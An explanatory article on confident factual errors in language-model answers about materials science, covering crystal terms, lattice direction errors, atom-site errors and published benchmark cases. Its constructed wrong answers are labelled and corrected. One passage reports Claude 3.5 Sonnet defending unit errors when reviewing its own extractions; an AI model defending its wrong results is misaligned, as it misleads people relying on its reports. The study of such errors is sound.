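# Confident factual errors in language-model answers to materials-science questions

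## What is a confident factual error in a materials-science answer?

A confident factual error is a false statement given with no sign of doubt. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about materials in fluent technical prose, and some of their statements are false but worded just like the true ones. The answer below, to the question of what chromium does in a ruby, contains two confident errors. It is a constructed example, not the output of any model.

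> Ruby is corundum, a crystalline aluminium oxide, in which chromium ions replace a small share of the aluminium ions. Each chromium ion sits at the centre of a tetrahedron of four oxygen ions. Because chromium and aluminium ions differ in size, the crystal lattice contracts slightly as the chromium content rises. The chromium ions absorb part of the visible light, which makes the stone red.

The sentence about the tetrahedron is false. Chromium in ruby replaces an aluminium ion at a site where six oxygen neighbours form a distorted octahedron, as Gaudry, Cabaret and colleagues describe in *Structural relaxations around Ti, Cr and Fe impurities in alpha-Al2O3*. A site error is a statement that gives an atom a position or neighbours it does not have.

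The sentence about contraction is also false. It is a direction error because it gives the right cause (ion size) and the right property (lattice size) but the wrong direction of change. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *Crystal structure and properties of Al2O3-Cr2O3 solid solutions with different Cr2O3 contents* that the lattice grows steadily as chromium oxide replaces aluminium oxide. The rest of the answer is true. Colourless corundum does turn red when a little chromium replaces aluminium, and *The Impact of Giulio Racah on Crystal- and Ligand-field Theories* (2011) traces the colour to transitions between the chromium ion's energy levels, at energies in the visible range.

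### The crystal terms

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in three dimensions, and its unit cell is the small block of atoms that repeats. The Online Dictionary of Crystallography's *Unit cell* entry defines it formally as a parallelepiped (a box with parallel opposite faces) built on three vectors. Lattice parameters are the lengths of the cell's edges and the angles between them. A general crystal needs six lattice parameters, but symmetry often reduces that number. Corundum needs only two lengths, because two edges of its cell are equal and the angles are fixed at 90°, 90° and 120°. Finger and Hazen (1978), in *Crystal structure and compression of ruby to 46 kbar*, measured those lengths in a ruby as *a* = 4.7607 and *c* = 12.9947 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre).

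A site is a position in the unit cell that a given kind of atom occupies. Its coordinates and its neighbours describe it, and the coordination number is the number of neighbours. IUPAC's standard chemistry glossary defines this as the number of other atoms directly linked to the atom in question, but notes that crystallographers use the term differently for ionic crystals. In a solid such as corundum, they count the nearest ions of opposite charge. Aluminium therefore has a coordination number of six, although three of the oxygens are 1.86 Å away and the other three are 1.97 Å away. The tetrahedron in the constructed answer would give aluminium a coordination number of four.

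A dopant is a foreign element added to a material, usually in small amounts, to change how it behaves. The synthetic ruby that Gaudry and colleagues examined contained about 1% chromium by weight. Dopant atoms can sit between the host's atoms or replace some of them, and chromium replaces aluminium in corundum. Chatterjee, Leistner and colleagues grew a crystal with nearly equal amounts of the two metals and found them sharing the aluminium positions one to one, in no particular order (*Thermodynamic mixing properties of corundum-eskolaite, α-(Al,Cr3+)2O3, crystalline solutions*, 1982).

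Most questions about materials follow a chain from composition through structure to property. *Materials Science and Engineering for the 1990s* (National Research Council, 1989) presents as a founding observation of the field that properties depend on structure and composition, which in turn result from how the material was made. The chromium series illustrates the chain. When Chatterjee and colleagues changed the composition from pure aluminium oxide to a mixture with 10% chromium oxide, the lattice parameters grew by about half a percent, *a* from 4.7592 to 4.7840 Å and *c* from 12.9918 to 13.0538 Å. Colour, a property, also changes across the series, from red to green at about 45% chromium oxide. In a gemstone the lattice grows very little. The *a* that Finger and Hazen measured exceeds the pure-oxide value by 0.0015 Å, not much more than their stated uncertainty of 0.0009 Å, so nobody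 would notice the direction error by looking at a ruby.

Other dopants, such as strontium in barium titanate, shrink the lattice because their ions are smaller than the ones they replace. Barium titanate is a ferroelectric, a crystal with a built-in electric polarisation that an applied field can reverse, and it loses that polarisation above its Curie temperature. Berenov, Le Goupil and Alford (2016), in *Effect of ionic radii on the Curie temperature in Ba1-x-ySrxCayTiO3 compounds*, measured a lattice parameter *a* of 3.9804 Å and a Curie temperature of 343 K with strontium on 20% of the barium sites, against 3.9657 Å and 294 K with strontium on 35%. In corundum, chromium ions are larger than the aluminium ions they replace (a radius of 0.615 Å against 0.535 Å, according to *Structural relaxation around substitutional Cr3+ in MgAl2O4* (2007)). So "the dopant shrinks the lattice" is true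 of strontium in barium titanate and false of chromium in corundum, even though the two claims are worded almost identically.

### How a model produces an answer

Lei, Docherty and Cooper (2024) explain to materials scientists how a language model generates text in *Materials science in the era of large language models*. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of writing. After "chromium makes the lattice", both "expand" and "contract" are grammatical. The basic loop includes no check against measurements, unless a developer has connected the model to a search tool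 or a database.

Later training adjusts the model toward answers that human raters prefer, which removes some falsehoods more readily than others. Lei and colleagues point out that raters would penalise a claim that the sky is green, but most would not notice if otherwise coherent text confused ferromagnets with ferrimagnets. (The atoms' magnetic moments line up in a ferromagnet, while in a ferrimagnet unequal moments point opposite ways and partly cancel.) Their account, from March 2024, describes the training methods of that time.

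In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace errors mainly to the statistical task of learning what language looks like, rather than to producing one word at a time, which human speakers also do. They prove that a model trained on error-free text would still be expected to generate some errors. They illustrate this with spelling and birthdays. Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to avoid misspellings. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has not seen the date in training cannot work it out, though it can still produce a well-formed date. Fluency follows patterns too, so a model can learn from thousands of papers on other materials how sentences about dopants usually run, without having learned which way one particular cell edge moves.

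### What counts as a confident error, and what does not

Researchers usually call false model output "hallucination", but papers define the term differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025 that had the word in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work.

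Kim and colleagues propose a strict definition: a hallucination is a confident incorrect response, and a response is confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They considered fluency as the test and rejected it, because nearly everything a current model writes is fluent. The definition looks only at wording. Had the constructed answer read "the lattice probably contracts, but check this", the statement would still be false, yet the reader would have a reason to look it up. (Whether a model's expressed sureness matches how often it is right is a separate matter, calibration.)

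Their label applies to the whole response, but a confident error is a single statement, and the ruby answer contains two such errors among true statements. The annotation rules of *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, class cautious answers as free of hallucination. They also class an otherwise sound answer with some inaccurate information this way, though annotators mark the false passage. Graders could therefore record the ruby answer as two errors, one or none, depending on the rules.

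Kim and colleagues also classify hallucinations by how the model responds when the question is reworded without adding hints. They call the error a semantic illusion if some rewording produces the correct answer, and a confabulation if none does and the answers never express doubt. The labels stop changing after about ten paraphrases. A user who gets "contracts" from one phrasing and "expands" from another can tell that the model is able to give the correct answer, but not which of the two it is.

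The same answers also contain several other faults that need different checks. One is omission. An answer that never mentions the oxygen neighbours may be useless to someone who needed the coordination number, but it contains no false statement.

An arithmetic slip is a mistake in calculating from correct facts. The volume of corundum's unit cell is *a*²*c*√3/2, which for Finger and Hazen's ruby comes to 255.1 Å³. If a model gives both lengths and the formula correctly but reports 235.1 Å³, its answer is false and may be confident, but anyone with a calculator can find the error without knowing crystallography. Kalai and colleagues saw a similar failure in counting when DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The direction error in the ruby answer is harder to catch because no calculation in the answer contradicts it.

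Specialists disagree about some statements. Ruby is red and emerald is green, but both owe their colour to chromium. A common textbook-style explanation was that the distance between the chromium and its oxygen neighbours differs in the two stones. *MgAl2O4:Cr3+ and emerald display a different colour* (2008) cites X-ray measurements that put the two distances within 0.01 Å of each other, proposes another explanation, and describes the origin of the colour in such oxides as still under debate. A model that gave one of the rival explanations in 2008 would have taken a side in an open question, and a grader could fairly object that it presented the matter as settled. That objection is different from calling the explanation false. The coordination number of chromium in ruby, by contrast, is not in dispute.

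A fabricated citation is a false statement about the literature. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, all of which were wrong. Errors like these can be checked in a library catalogue, but whether a reference exists does not determine whether the claim about a crystal it is cited for is true.

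Another common division is between factual errors and unfaithfulness. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates output that conflicts with world knowledge from output that departs from the material or instructions in the prompt. The second is the older meaning of "hallucination". Kim and colleagues note that early language-processing research used the word for text unfaithful to a source. Suppose a user pastes in a paper reporting 1% chromium and the model's summary gives 10%. The summary is unfaithful, whatever the crystal actually contains. If the paper wrongly reports that chromium shrinks the lattice and the summary repeats this, the summary is faithful but factually wrong. The ruby answer had no source to depart from, so both of its errors are factual.

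### The first trials, in 2023

Materials researchers began testing chatbots on their own subjects within months of ChatGPT's release. Zijian Hong of Zhejiang University asked it for scripts to build crystal structures, run simulations and plot the results. In *Will ChatGPT replace computational materials scientists?*, Hong recalled that the scripts did not work at all on 20 February 2023. Twenty days later, the answers were closer to correct and the chatbot could fix its work when Hong supplied the right lattice structure, but it still made simple mistakes.

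In *Can ChatGPT be used to generate scientific hypotheses?*, Park, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 in materials chemistry, physics and quantum information, and found it "knowledgeable, frequently wrong, and interesting to talk to". Asked about liquid electrolytes for batteries, GPT-4 gave the correct design criteria, but then proposed hydroxyl and amine groups for a new electrolyte, and the researchers had to steer it away from them. When discussing magnons, which are waves of magnetic disturbance in a solid, it made a doubtful link between two concepts. Park and colleagues suspected that the link was based on little more than the concepts' similar names.

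The researchers also asked GPT-4 three times whether a kind of superconductivity that magnons might cause would be stronger or weaker in magnetic topological materials. It answered "weaker", then "stronger", then that it could be either. The researchers thought earlier exchanges in the conversation had swayed it each time. Because the question had no established answer, the changing answers are evidence that GPT-4 was inconsistent, but not that any particular answer was false. The trial also did not produce an error rate, because the researchers were looking for hypotheses worth testing, chose their own prompts, and reported impressions. They expected obvious errors about the physical world to become rarer.

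"Frequently wrong" describes GPT-4 in 2023, and models have changed greatly since then. Kim and colleagues observed in October 2026 that models increasingly flag uncertainty in their answers, which leaves confident errors as the larger part of their remaining errors.

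## How can an answer get the direction of an effect backwards?

One wrong word, such as "contracts" in the constructed ruby answer, can reverse the direction of an effect. For lattices, the direction often depends on a plus or minus sign in a short formula, and every later calculation uses that sign.

### Vegard's law and a film on silicon

When two substances with the same crystal structure mix in one crystal, the lattice parameter of the mixture usually lies close to the weighted average of the two pure values. Lars Vegard found this pattern in 1921. For a mixture of A and B in which B makes up a fraction x, Vegard's law is

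a(x) = (1 − x)a_A + x a_B

where a_A and a_B are the lattice parameters of pure A and pure B. Rearranging gives a(x) = a_A + x(a_B − a_A), so adding B to A expands the lattice if a_B is larger than a_A and shrinks it if a_B is smaller.

Silicon and germanium suit the law well because they share a structure and mix in any proportion. Silicon's lattice parameter is 5.431 Å and germanium's is 5.658 Å. An alloy with 20% germanium should therefore have a lattice parameter of 0.8 × 5.431 + 0.2 × 5.658 = 5.476 Å, which is 0.84% larger than pure silicon's. The law is empirical, and real silicon-germanium falls slightly below the straight line, but the difference is less than 0.01 Å, too little to reverse the expansion. The atom-by-atom simulations in *Dopant concentration effects on Si1-xGex crystals for emerging light-source technologies* (2024) also gave a roughly linear change with germanium content.

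Whether alloying expands or shrinks the lattice in silicon-germanium depends on which element is the host. Adding germanium to silicon expands the lattice, while adding silicon to germanium shrinks it. An answer can therefore get the direction backwards by describing the effect for the wrong host.

Suppose an engineer grows a film of the 20% alloy on a silicon wafer. While the film is thin, its atoms line up with the silicon atoms below, so its lattice parameter along the surface is 5.431 Å instead of its natural 5.476 Å. The wafer squeezes the film sideways (compressive strain), which makes the film slightly taller. The table compares this with a made-up answer that gets the size of the change in lattice parameter right but claims that germanium shrinks the lattice. The strain is the wafer's lattice parameter minus the film's natural one, divided by the film's natural one.

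| Film with 20% germanium on silicon | Correct sign | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Natural lattice parameter | 5.476 Å | 5.386 Å |
| Strain along the surface | −0.83% (compressive) | +0.84% (tensile) |
| Lattice parameter perpendicular to the surface | about 5.51 Å | about 5.35 Å |

The engineer who trusts the reversed answer expects a stretched film, with an X-ray diffraction peak at a higher angle than silicon's. The film's peak would actually appear at a lower angle, because wider spacings diffract at lower angles, and the engineer might decide that a good film had gone wrong.

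A reversed sign could also lead to a wrong design decision. Chipmakers put silicon-germanium at both ends of the silicon channel in some transistors. The alloy's larger lattice compresses the channel, which speeds up holes, the positive charge carriers. Someone who had the sign backwards would expect a stretched channel, which favours electrons, and would choose the alloy for the wrong kind of transistor. Other calculations would not reveal the error. The thickness at which a film starts to form defects, for example, depends mainly on the size of the mismatch, which is almost the same in both columns.

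### Where a rule of thumb gives the wrong sign

In silicon-germanium the simplest rule works: bigger atoms make a bigger lattice. In other materials an equally reasonable rule fails.

Ceria (cerium dioxide) loses some of its oxygen when it is hot and the surrounding gas contains little oxygen. It expands as a result, though a reader might expect a crystal to shrink when atoms leave it. Each departing oxygen atom leaves two electrons behind, which turn two Ce⁴⁺ ions into larger Ce³⁺ ions. For ions with eight neighbours, standard tables give radii of 0.97 Å for Ce⁴⁺ and 1.143 Å for Ce³⁺. The vacancies pull the lattice in a little, but the growth of the cerium ions outweighs that. If one oxygen atom in forty is missing, the cell edge lengthens by roughly half a percent from its normal 5.41 Å.

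Lithium cobalt oxide, LiCoO₂, is a common battery cathode made of cobalt-oxygen layers with lithium between them. Charging the battery pulls lithium out, which at first moves the layers apart, although it is natural to expect them to close up. The *c* axis, which runs across the layers, grows from about 14.05 Å to about 14.4 Å as the first half of the lithium leaves, because fewer positive lithium ions remain to hold the negatively charged oxygen layers together. When most of the lithium has left, *c* falls sharply. The *a* axis, which runs along the layers, shortens slightly during the first half of lithium removal. So "the lattice shrinks as lithium leaves" is true or false depending on the axis and on how far the battery has charged.

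Carbon in steel also changes the lengths of two crystal axes in opposite directions. In martensite, the hard form of steel produced by very fast cooling, carbon atoms trapped in gaps between the iron atoms stretch the cubic cell along one edge. A widely used fit gives the long edge as *c* = 2.866 + 0.116*w* and the other two as *a* = 2.866 − 0.013*w*, in ångströms, where *w* is the percentage of carbon by weight. At 1% carbon, *c* = 2.982 Å and *a* = 2.853 Å. The cell's volume is about 3% larger than that of pure iron, even though two of its three edges are shorter. An answer that says "carbon expands the lattice" is therefore fair as a summary of the volume but gets the direction of the change in *a* backwards.

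Boron poses a different problem because the size rule works but gives opposite results in diamond and silicon. Boron atoms are larger than carbon atoms and smaller than silicon atoms. In the simulations in *Structural effects of boron doping in diamond crystals for gamma-ray light-source applications* (2025), replacing 5% of diamond's carbon atoms with boron expanded the lattice by about 0.25%. In silicon, boron contracts the lattice. *Unlocking extreme doping and strain in epitaxial monocrystalline silicon* (2026) discusses experiments showing that some boron-containing defects contract it 26% less than single boron atoms on silicon sites do, so the size of the effect also depends on how the boron is arranged. A writer could describe both materials in nearly the same sentence, changing only the host's name and the verb.

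### Published cases

The clearest published example of a direction error is in *MSQA*, a benchmark of graduate-level materials questions (Cheung, Shen and colleagues, 2025). One question concerned block copolymers, whose chains join stretches of different polymers. It asked how the length of the stretch of polysarcosine, a water-soluble polymer, affects how much protein sticks to a surface. A model answered that a copolymer with a short stretch, for example 4 to 10 units, "tends to adsorb more proteins", which Cheung and colleagues mark as incorrect.

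The error is easy to miss because the answer gives a mechanism and never contradicts itself. According to the answer, a short polysarcosine stretch leaves the water-repelling part of the chain exposed, where proteins can attach, while a longer stretch of 20 to 50 units covers the surface better and keeps proteins away. The answer's summary repeats this trend. Cheung and colleagues do not mark these later statements as wrong, although they express the same trend. They do not name the model. They also do not print the correct answer, so a reader cannot tell whether the true trend is the reverse at every length or changes direction at some length. Short chains may shield a surface better because they can pack more densely on it, which would make this another exception to a sensible rule.

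The mechanism the answer describes is also flawed. It includes poly(L-lysine) and poly(ethylene oxide) as examples of water-repelling polymers, but both dissolve in water.

The other case is an error in a model's reasoning rather than its final answer. In *AtomWorld*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to edit a crystal to raise or lower a chosen property, then calculated the property from quantum mechanics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to raise the bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of CdAs₂, a compound of cadmium and arsenic. It proposed replacing cadmium with zinc, the element directly above it in the periodic table, on the grounds that zinc is smaller and "more electronegative" (attracts shared electrons more strongly). Zinc is smaller, but it is slightly less electronegative than cadmium, at 1.65 against 1.69 by the paper's figures.

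Electronegativity usually falls going down a column of the periodic table, so Gemini's statement fits the general trend but is wrong for this pair. The edit still succeeded in raising the calculated bulk modulus, so a user who checked only the result would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Lv and colleagues suggest that stronger covalent bonding between zinc and arsenic likely caused the increase. They write that Gemini attributed it to more ionic bonds, but the trace they print refers to "more covalent bonds", so Gemini's explanation may have been closer to theirs on this point than they acknowledge.

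Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the nine models in this test. It succeeded in 80% of the tasks on band gap (the energy an electron needs to start conducting) and 60% of those on bulk modulus. OpenAI's o3 succeeded in 70% and 30%, respectively. Each percentage is based on ten crystals, so the result for one crystal changes it by ten points. A model also failed if its edited file was unusable, so the scores don't measure exactly how often models got the direction wrong.

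No published transcript appears to show a model answer in which a lattice parameter grows when it really shrinks, or the reverse. The nearest case is an error in data extraction. In *Expert-Grounded Automatic Prompt Engineering for Extracting Lattice Constants of High-Entropy Alloys*, Liu, Booth and colleagues (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to collect lattice parameters from more than 2,000 papers, most of them about alloys that combine several metals in substantial amounts. For an alloy of cobalt, chromium, nickel, vanadium and carbon, Claude reported 10.9 Å, which is the lattice parameter of small chromium carbide particles inside the alloy. The surrounding metal has a much smaller lattice parameter.

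Claude took a lattice parameter of 2.55 Å from another paper, but that number was the Burgers vector, the distance by which part of a crystal shifts when it slips. In a face-centred cubic metal, a Burgers vector of that length corresponds to a lattice parameter of 3.61 Å. These mistakes can lead a reader to get the direction of an effect wrong. Anyone who compared the 2.55 Å entry with a correct 3.6 Å for a related alloy would conclude that the change of composition had reduced the lattice parameter by almost a third.

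When Claude 3.5 Sonnet reviewed its own extractions, it correctly identified the Burgers vector but defended some unit errors, such as a lattice parameter of 0.319 Å where the paper had 3.19 Å. Newer models made fewer mistakes. On a check set of 46 papers, Claude 4.5 Sonnet made two lattice-parameter errors and reported no alloys that didn't belong in the results.

### A test that scores the change in volume

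A 2026 benchmark came closer to testing the direction of an effect. In *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials*, Edamadaka, Ramesh and colleagues connected a language model to two other networks, one that reads atomic positions and one that generates crystal structures. Their ALM Edit model takes a crystal and a written instruction and returns a changed crystal.

The instruction in the doping task is to replace one element with another. ALM Edit passes if the old element is gone, the new one is present in about the right proportion, the structure is physically valid, and the atoms have not just been relabeled in their old positions. The strain task uses the same instruction but also scores the cell's volume. After a program lets the generated crystal settle into a nearby low-energy shape, the crystal passes if its strain relative to the original differs by less than 5%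 from that of the reference crystal.

Edamadaka and colleagues also asked for a new arrangement of the same atoms with a larger or smaller volume. They gave the same tasks to three OpenAI models, which had to write the crystal out as a text file.

| Success rate | Doping | Strain | Larger volume | Smaller volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALM Edit | 87.9% | 15.1% | 45.1% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 1.8% |
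| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

ALM Edit usually put the right elements into the crystal, but only about one in six of those crystals also had the right strain. That figure isn't a rate of direction errors, because the failures include crystals that expanded too much as well as crystals that shrank. If the 5% limit means five percentage points of strain, a small reversal such as the one in the silicon-germanium film (+0.84% against −0.84%) would pass.

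The GPT models' zeros are even weaker evidence about direction, because those models almost never passed the doping task, and a crystal had to meet that task's conditions before its strain could count. The ban on relabelling may explain much of this failure. Lv and colleagues found that changing one atom's element in a crystal file was among the easiest edits for language models, but a model that does only that fails the doping task.

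Requests to raise or lower a crystal's formation energy, the energy of forming it from its elements, test direction more cleanly. ALM Edit moved the energy the right way in 61% of the requests to raise it and 62% of the requests to lower it, compared with 44% and 41% for GPT-5.2. Guessing would be right about half the time, although here too an unusable crystal counted as a failure.

### Why the direction might flip

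A model may get the direction backwards by applying a general rule to a case where the rule fails. For example, the rule that removing atoms shrinks a crystal gives the wrong answer for ceria, and Gemini's statement about zinc fits the same pattern. The closest experiment used questions about public policy instead of materials. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) asked models whether a policy had increased an outcome, decreased it or made no significant difference. In one group of questions where the true answer was an increase, 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease". Choosing at random between the two wrong options would have given about 50%.

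The models did worst on counter-intuitive findings, which they got right 39% of the time. In one well-known study, for example, more parents came late to daycare centres after a fine for lateness began. Asking each question ten times and taking the majority answer raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%, because the models kept giving the same wrong answers. A wrongly applied rule would produce such consistent errors. In 2023, by contrast, GPT-4 gave changing answers about magnetic superconductivity and seems to have had no settled answer. But the experiment recorded only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether a rule caused them, and nobody appears to have repeated it with exceptions like ceria.

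One result on crystals suggests that models do not always over-apply general rules. When Lv and colleagues asked models to write out standard structures, the models got the famous example of each type, such as table salt, right more often than less familiar compounds with the same arrangement of atoms. A model that had learned the arrangement as a rule should have got both right. The test had only 20 items, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 got nearly all of them right, but the weaker models' results imply that accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in print as well as on whether it follows a rule. A weaker model might be right about the expansion of ceria, which materials scientists often discuss, and wrong about an obscure oxide that behaves the same way.

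Another possible explanation is that opposite claims occur in similar sentences, and the model repeats the more common claim even when the rarer one is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* by training models on text they fully controlled. The text contained pairs of true facts that shared most of their wording but had different answers, with one fact appearing more often than the other. The trained models still gave the common fact's answer to questions about the rare one. The paper's everyday example is a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea.

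Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with a ratio R. This is the probability that a model gives the common answer to the rare question, divided by the probability that it gives that answer to the common question, where it is correct. They found that

R = α log(P/P_c)

where P is how many times more often the common fact appears in the training data, and α and P_c are constants. Under this law, moving from 2:1 to 10:1 raises R by as much as moving from 10:1 to 50:1. R also rose when the two facts shared more of their wording. The boron sentences meet both conditions if, as seems likely, boron-doped silicon appears in print far more often than boron-doped diamond. The words about boron and the lattice are the same, and only "silicon" or "diamond" decides the verb.

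The experiment on controlled data is strong evidence that the mechanism exists. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of it in OLMo, an existing model whose training text is public, and in models of up to 13 billion parameters that they trained further on tasks including the order of events, where swapping "before" and "after" reverses the answer. They did not test dopants. They also found that R increased with model size. This does not mean that larger models will make more materials errors, because R describes competition between two facts under fixed conditions, and larger models are often better overall. For example, Lv and colleagues tested models on accurate crystal descriptions and copies in which one sentence came from a different crystal, and the larger Qwen3 models separated the true descriptions from the false ones more clearly.

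ALM Edit shows a similar bias toward the common answer in a model that generates crystals. Several of its training tasks asked for a crystal with lower energy. When Edamadaka and colleagues fed more text into the part that passes instructions to the crystal generator, the share of correct responses to "raise the energy" dropped below half, while the share for the almost identically worded "lower the energy" went up. They conclude that the extra text diluted the instruction, so the model defaulted to the low-energy structures it had mostly learned to produce. A chatbot writes explanations rather than generating structures, so it may fail in other ways.

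A model may also confuse two axes or two dopants and apply a true statement to the wrong one. "Carbon lengthens the cell edge" is true of *c* in martensite but false of *a*. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a general form of this error. When a question contains several conditions, one can cause the model to neglect another and merge facts that belong to different cases. Claude made the same kind of mistake when it assigned the chromium carbide value to a whole alloy, even though it had been given the correct paper.

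The explanation is still conjecture for axes and dopants. Martensite would be a simple test, because a model could answer separate questions about *c*, *a* and the volume. A model that answered "longer" for both axes would probably be applying the behaviour of *c* to *a*. A model that got both axes right but said that the volume shrinks would have a different problem, because the volume is calculated by multiplying the axis lengths.

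## How can an answer put atoms in the wrong place?

An answer can put atoms in the wrong place using position words that are each correct in some description of the crystal. "Corner", "face" and "edge" are all real positions in a unit cell, and which atom occupies each position depends partly on where the writer puts the cell's origin.

### How crystallographers state a position

Crystallographers give an atom's position as three fractions of the cell's edges. The point (½, ½, ½) lies halfway along all three edges, at the centre of the cell, however large the cell is. Because the cell repeats, adding 1 to any coordinate leads to an identical point in the next cell. The eight corners are therefore a single position, (0, 0, 0). In a cubic cell with edge *a*, the distance between two points is

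d = a√(Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)

where Δx, Δy and Δz are the differences between their fractional coordinates.

Symmetry sorts the points in a crystal's repeating cell into sets called Wyckoff positions. A crystal's space group is the complete list of rotations, reflections and shifts that leave the crystal looking the same, and there are 230 such groups. If one of these operations moves an oxygen atom onto another oxygen atom, the two belong to the same Wyckoff position. The standard tables label each position with the number of points it has in one cell, followed by a letter. In the space group Pm-3m, 1a is the corner of the cell, 1b is its centre, 3c is the centres of its faces and 3d is the midpoints of its edges.

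The six faces provide only three points per cell because two cells share each face. The twelve edges also provide three, because four cells share each edge.

### Strontium titanate: two right descriptions and a wrong mixture

Strontium titanate (SrTiO₃) is a perovskite, one of a large family of crystals that share a basic structure. *Stress-Testing Multimodal Foundation Models for Crystallographic Reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) lists it as cubic, with a lattice parameter of 3.9053 Å and the space group Pm-3m. The following description of strontium titanate is a constructed example that contains a site error.

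> In cubic strontium titanate, strontium ions sit at the corners of the unit cell and a titanium ion sits at its centre. The oxygen ions sit at the midpoints of the cell's edges, where they form an octahedron around the titanium.

With strontium at the corners and titanium at the centre, oxygen belongs at the face centres. Titanium at (½, ½, ½) is *a*/2, or 1.95 Å, from oxygen at (½, ½, 0), and has six oxygen neighbours at that distance, one on each face. Strontium has twelve oxygen neighbours at *a*/√2, or 2.76 Å.

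Moving the oxygens to the edge midpoints swaps these surroundings. Titanium at the centre now has twelve oxygens at 2.76 Å, and strontium has six at 1.95 Å. A reader can spot the mistake without calculation, because an octahedron has six corners and a cube has twelve edges. The distances are also implausible. Standard ionic radii (1.18 Å for strontium with six neighbours and 1.40 Å for oxygen) add up to 2.58 Å, so the description places strontium and oxygen more than half an ångström too close together.

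Yet "oxygen sits on the edge midpoints" is correct in many papers, because a crystallographer may put the cell's origin on any atom. Adding ½ to every coordinate moves titanium from (½, ½, ½) to (1, 1, 1), which is the same as the corner (0, 0, 0). Strontium moves to the centre. The oxygen at (½, ½, 0) moves to (1, 1, ½), which is the same as (0, 0, ½), the midpoint of an edge. The distances between atoms don't change. The constructed answer is wrong because it combines the metal positions from one description with the oxygen positions from the other.

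| At the corners | At the centre | Oxygen | Oxygens around Ti | Oxygens around Sr | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sr | Ti | face centres | 6 at 1.95 Å | 12 at 2.76 Å | correct |
| Ti | Sr | edge midpoints | 6 at 1.95 Å | 12 at 2.76 Å | correct |
| Sr | Ti | edge midpoints | 12 at 2.76 Å | 6 at 1.95 Å | wrong |
| Ti | Sr | face centres | 12 at 2.76 Å | 6 at 1.95 Å | wrong |

A grader who knows only the first row might mark the second as an error. The Wyckoff letters are no more reliable than the words, since the same shift of origin turns 1a into 1b and 3c into 3d. Whether "oxygen occupies 3c" is true therefore depends on which metal occupies 1a. Neighbours and distances are better to compare because they do not depend on the origin.

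The wrong structure is the real one with the strontium and titanium atoms swapped. It has the right formula, cell edge, density and space group, so someone who checked only those four would accept it.

The standard tables offer two origins for silicon's space group, so a silicon atom may sit at (0, 0, 0) in one source and at (⅛, ⅛, ⅛) in another. The names of the axes can change too. Calcium titanate, a distorted perovskite, has one long cell edge of about 7.64 Å. That edge is *b* in the Pnma setting and *c* in the Pbnm setting, though both are settings of space group 62. An answer that combines the space group from one setting with the cell edges from the other gives the crystal the wrong shape.

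Programs can also mix conventions. In *IRIS*, Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a workflow that generates a series of distorted crystals and calculates their energies. They warn that a mismatch of origin or atom order between two programs can pass every check and produce energies that are "smooth but wrong". For the layered oxide Ca₃Ti₂O₇, all 1,372 crystals in their main grid had the expected space group, but further checks caught four errors that had left the space group unchanged, including one in which the atoms were in the wrong order. These errors came from the crystallographic processing, not from a language model's explanation, but they confirm that a correct space group is weak evidence that the atoms are in the right places.

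### Carbon in iron

A sensible rule gives the wrong site for carbon in iron. Iron at room temperature is body-centred cubic, with atoms at the corners and centre of a cubic cell whose edge *a* is 2.866 Å. If the atoms are hard balls that touch along the cube's long diagonal, each has a radius of √3*a*/4, or 1.24 Å. Carbon atoms sit in the gaps between the iron atoms, and there are two kinds of gap.

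| Gap | Example position | Nearest iron atoms | Radius of a ball that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octahedral | (½, ½, 0) | 2 at 1.43 Å, 4 at 2.03 Å | 0.19 Å |
| Tetrahedral | (½, ¼, 0) | 4 at 1.60 Å | 0.36 Å |

Carbon occupies the octahedral gap, but a model (or a student) might place it in the tetrahedral gap because that gap holds a ball nearly twice as wide.

The rule fails because carbon, with a radius of about 0.77 Å, is too big for either gap and has to push iron atoms aside. The unstrained distance between an iron atom and a carbon atom would be roughly 1.24 + 0.77 = 2.01 Å. In the octahedral gap, four of the six iron atoms are already that far away, so carbon needs to push only two apart. It pushes them along a cube edge, the direction in which iron is least stiff, about half as stiff as along the long diagonal. In the tetrahedral gap, all four neighbours are too close and have to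 move. Calculations put carbon's energy there about 0.9 electronvolts higher, and a carbon atom passes through the tetrahedral gap only briefly as it moves between octahedral gaps.

The pair of displaced iron atoms also explains why carbon lengthens only one axis of martensite. When most of the carbon atoms occupy octahedral gaps that point the same way, the displacements they cause add up along that axis.

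In face-centred cubic iron, the form that is stable at high temperature, the octahedral gap is larger than the tetrahedral one, at about 0.5 Å against 0.3 Å. Carbon takes the octahedral gap in both forms of iron, so the claim that it takes the largest gap is true only of the face-centred form.

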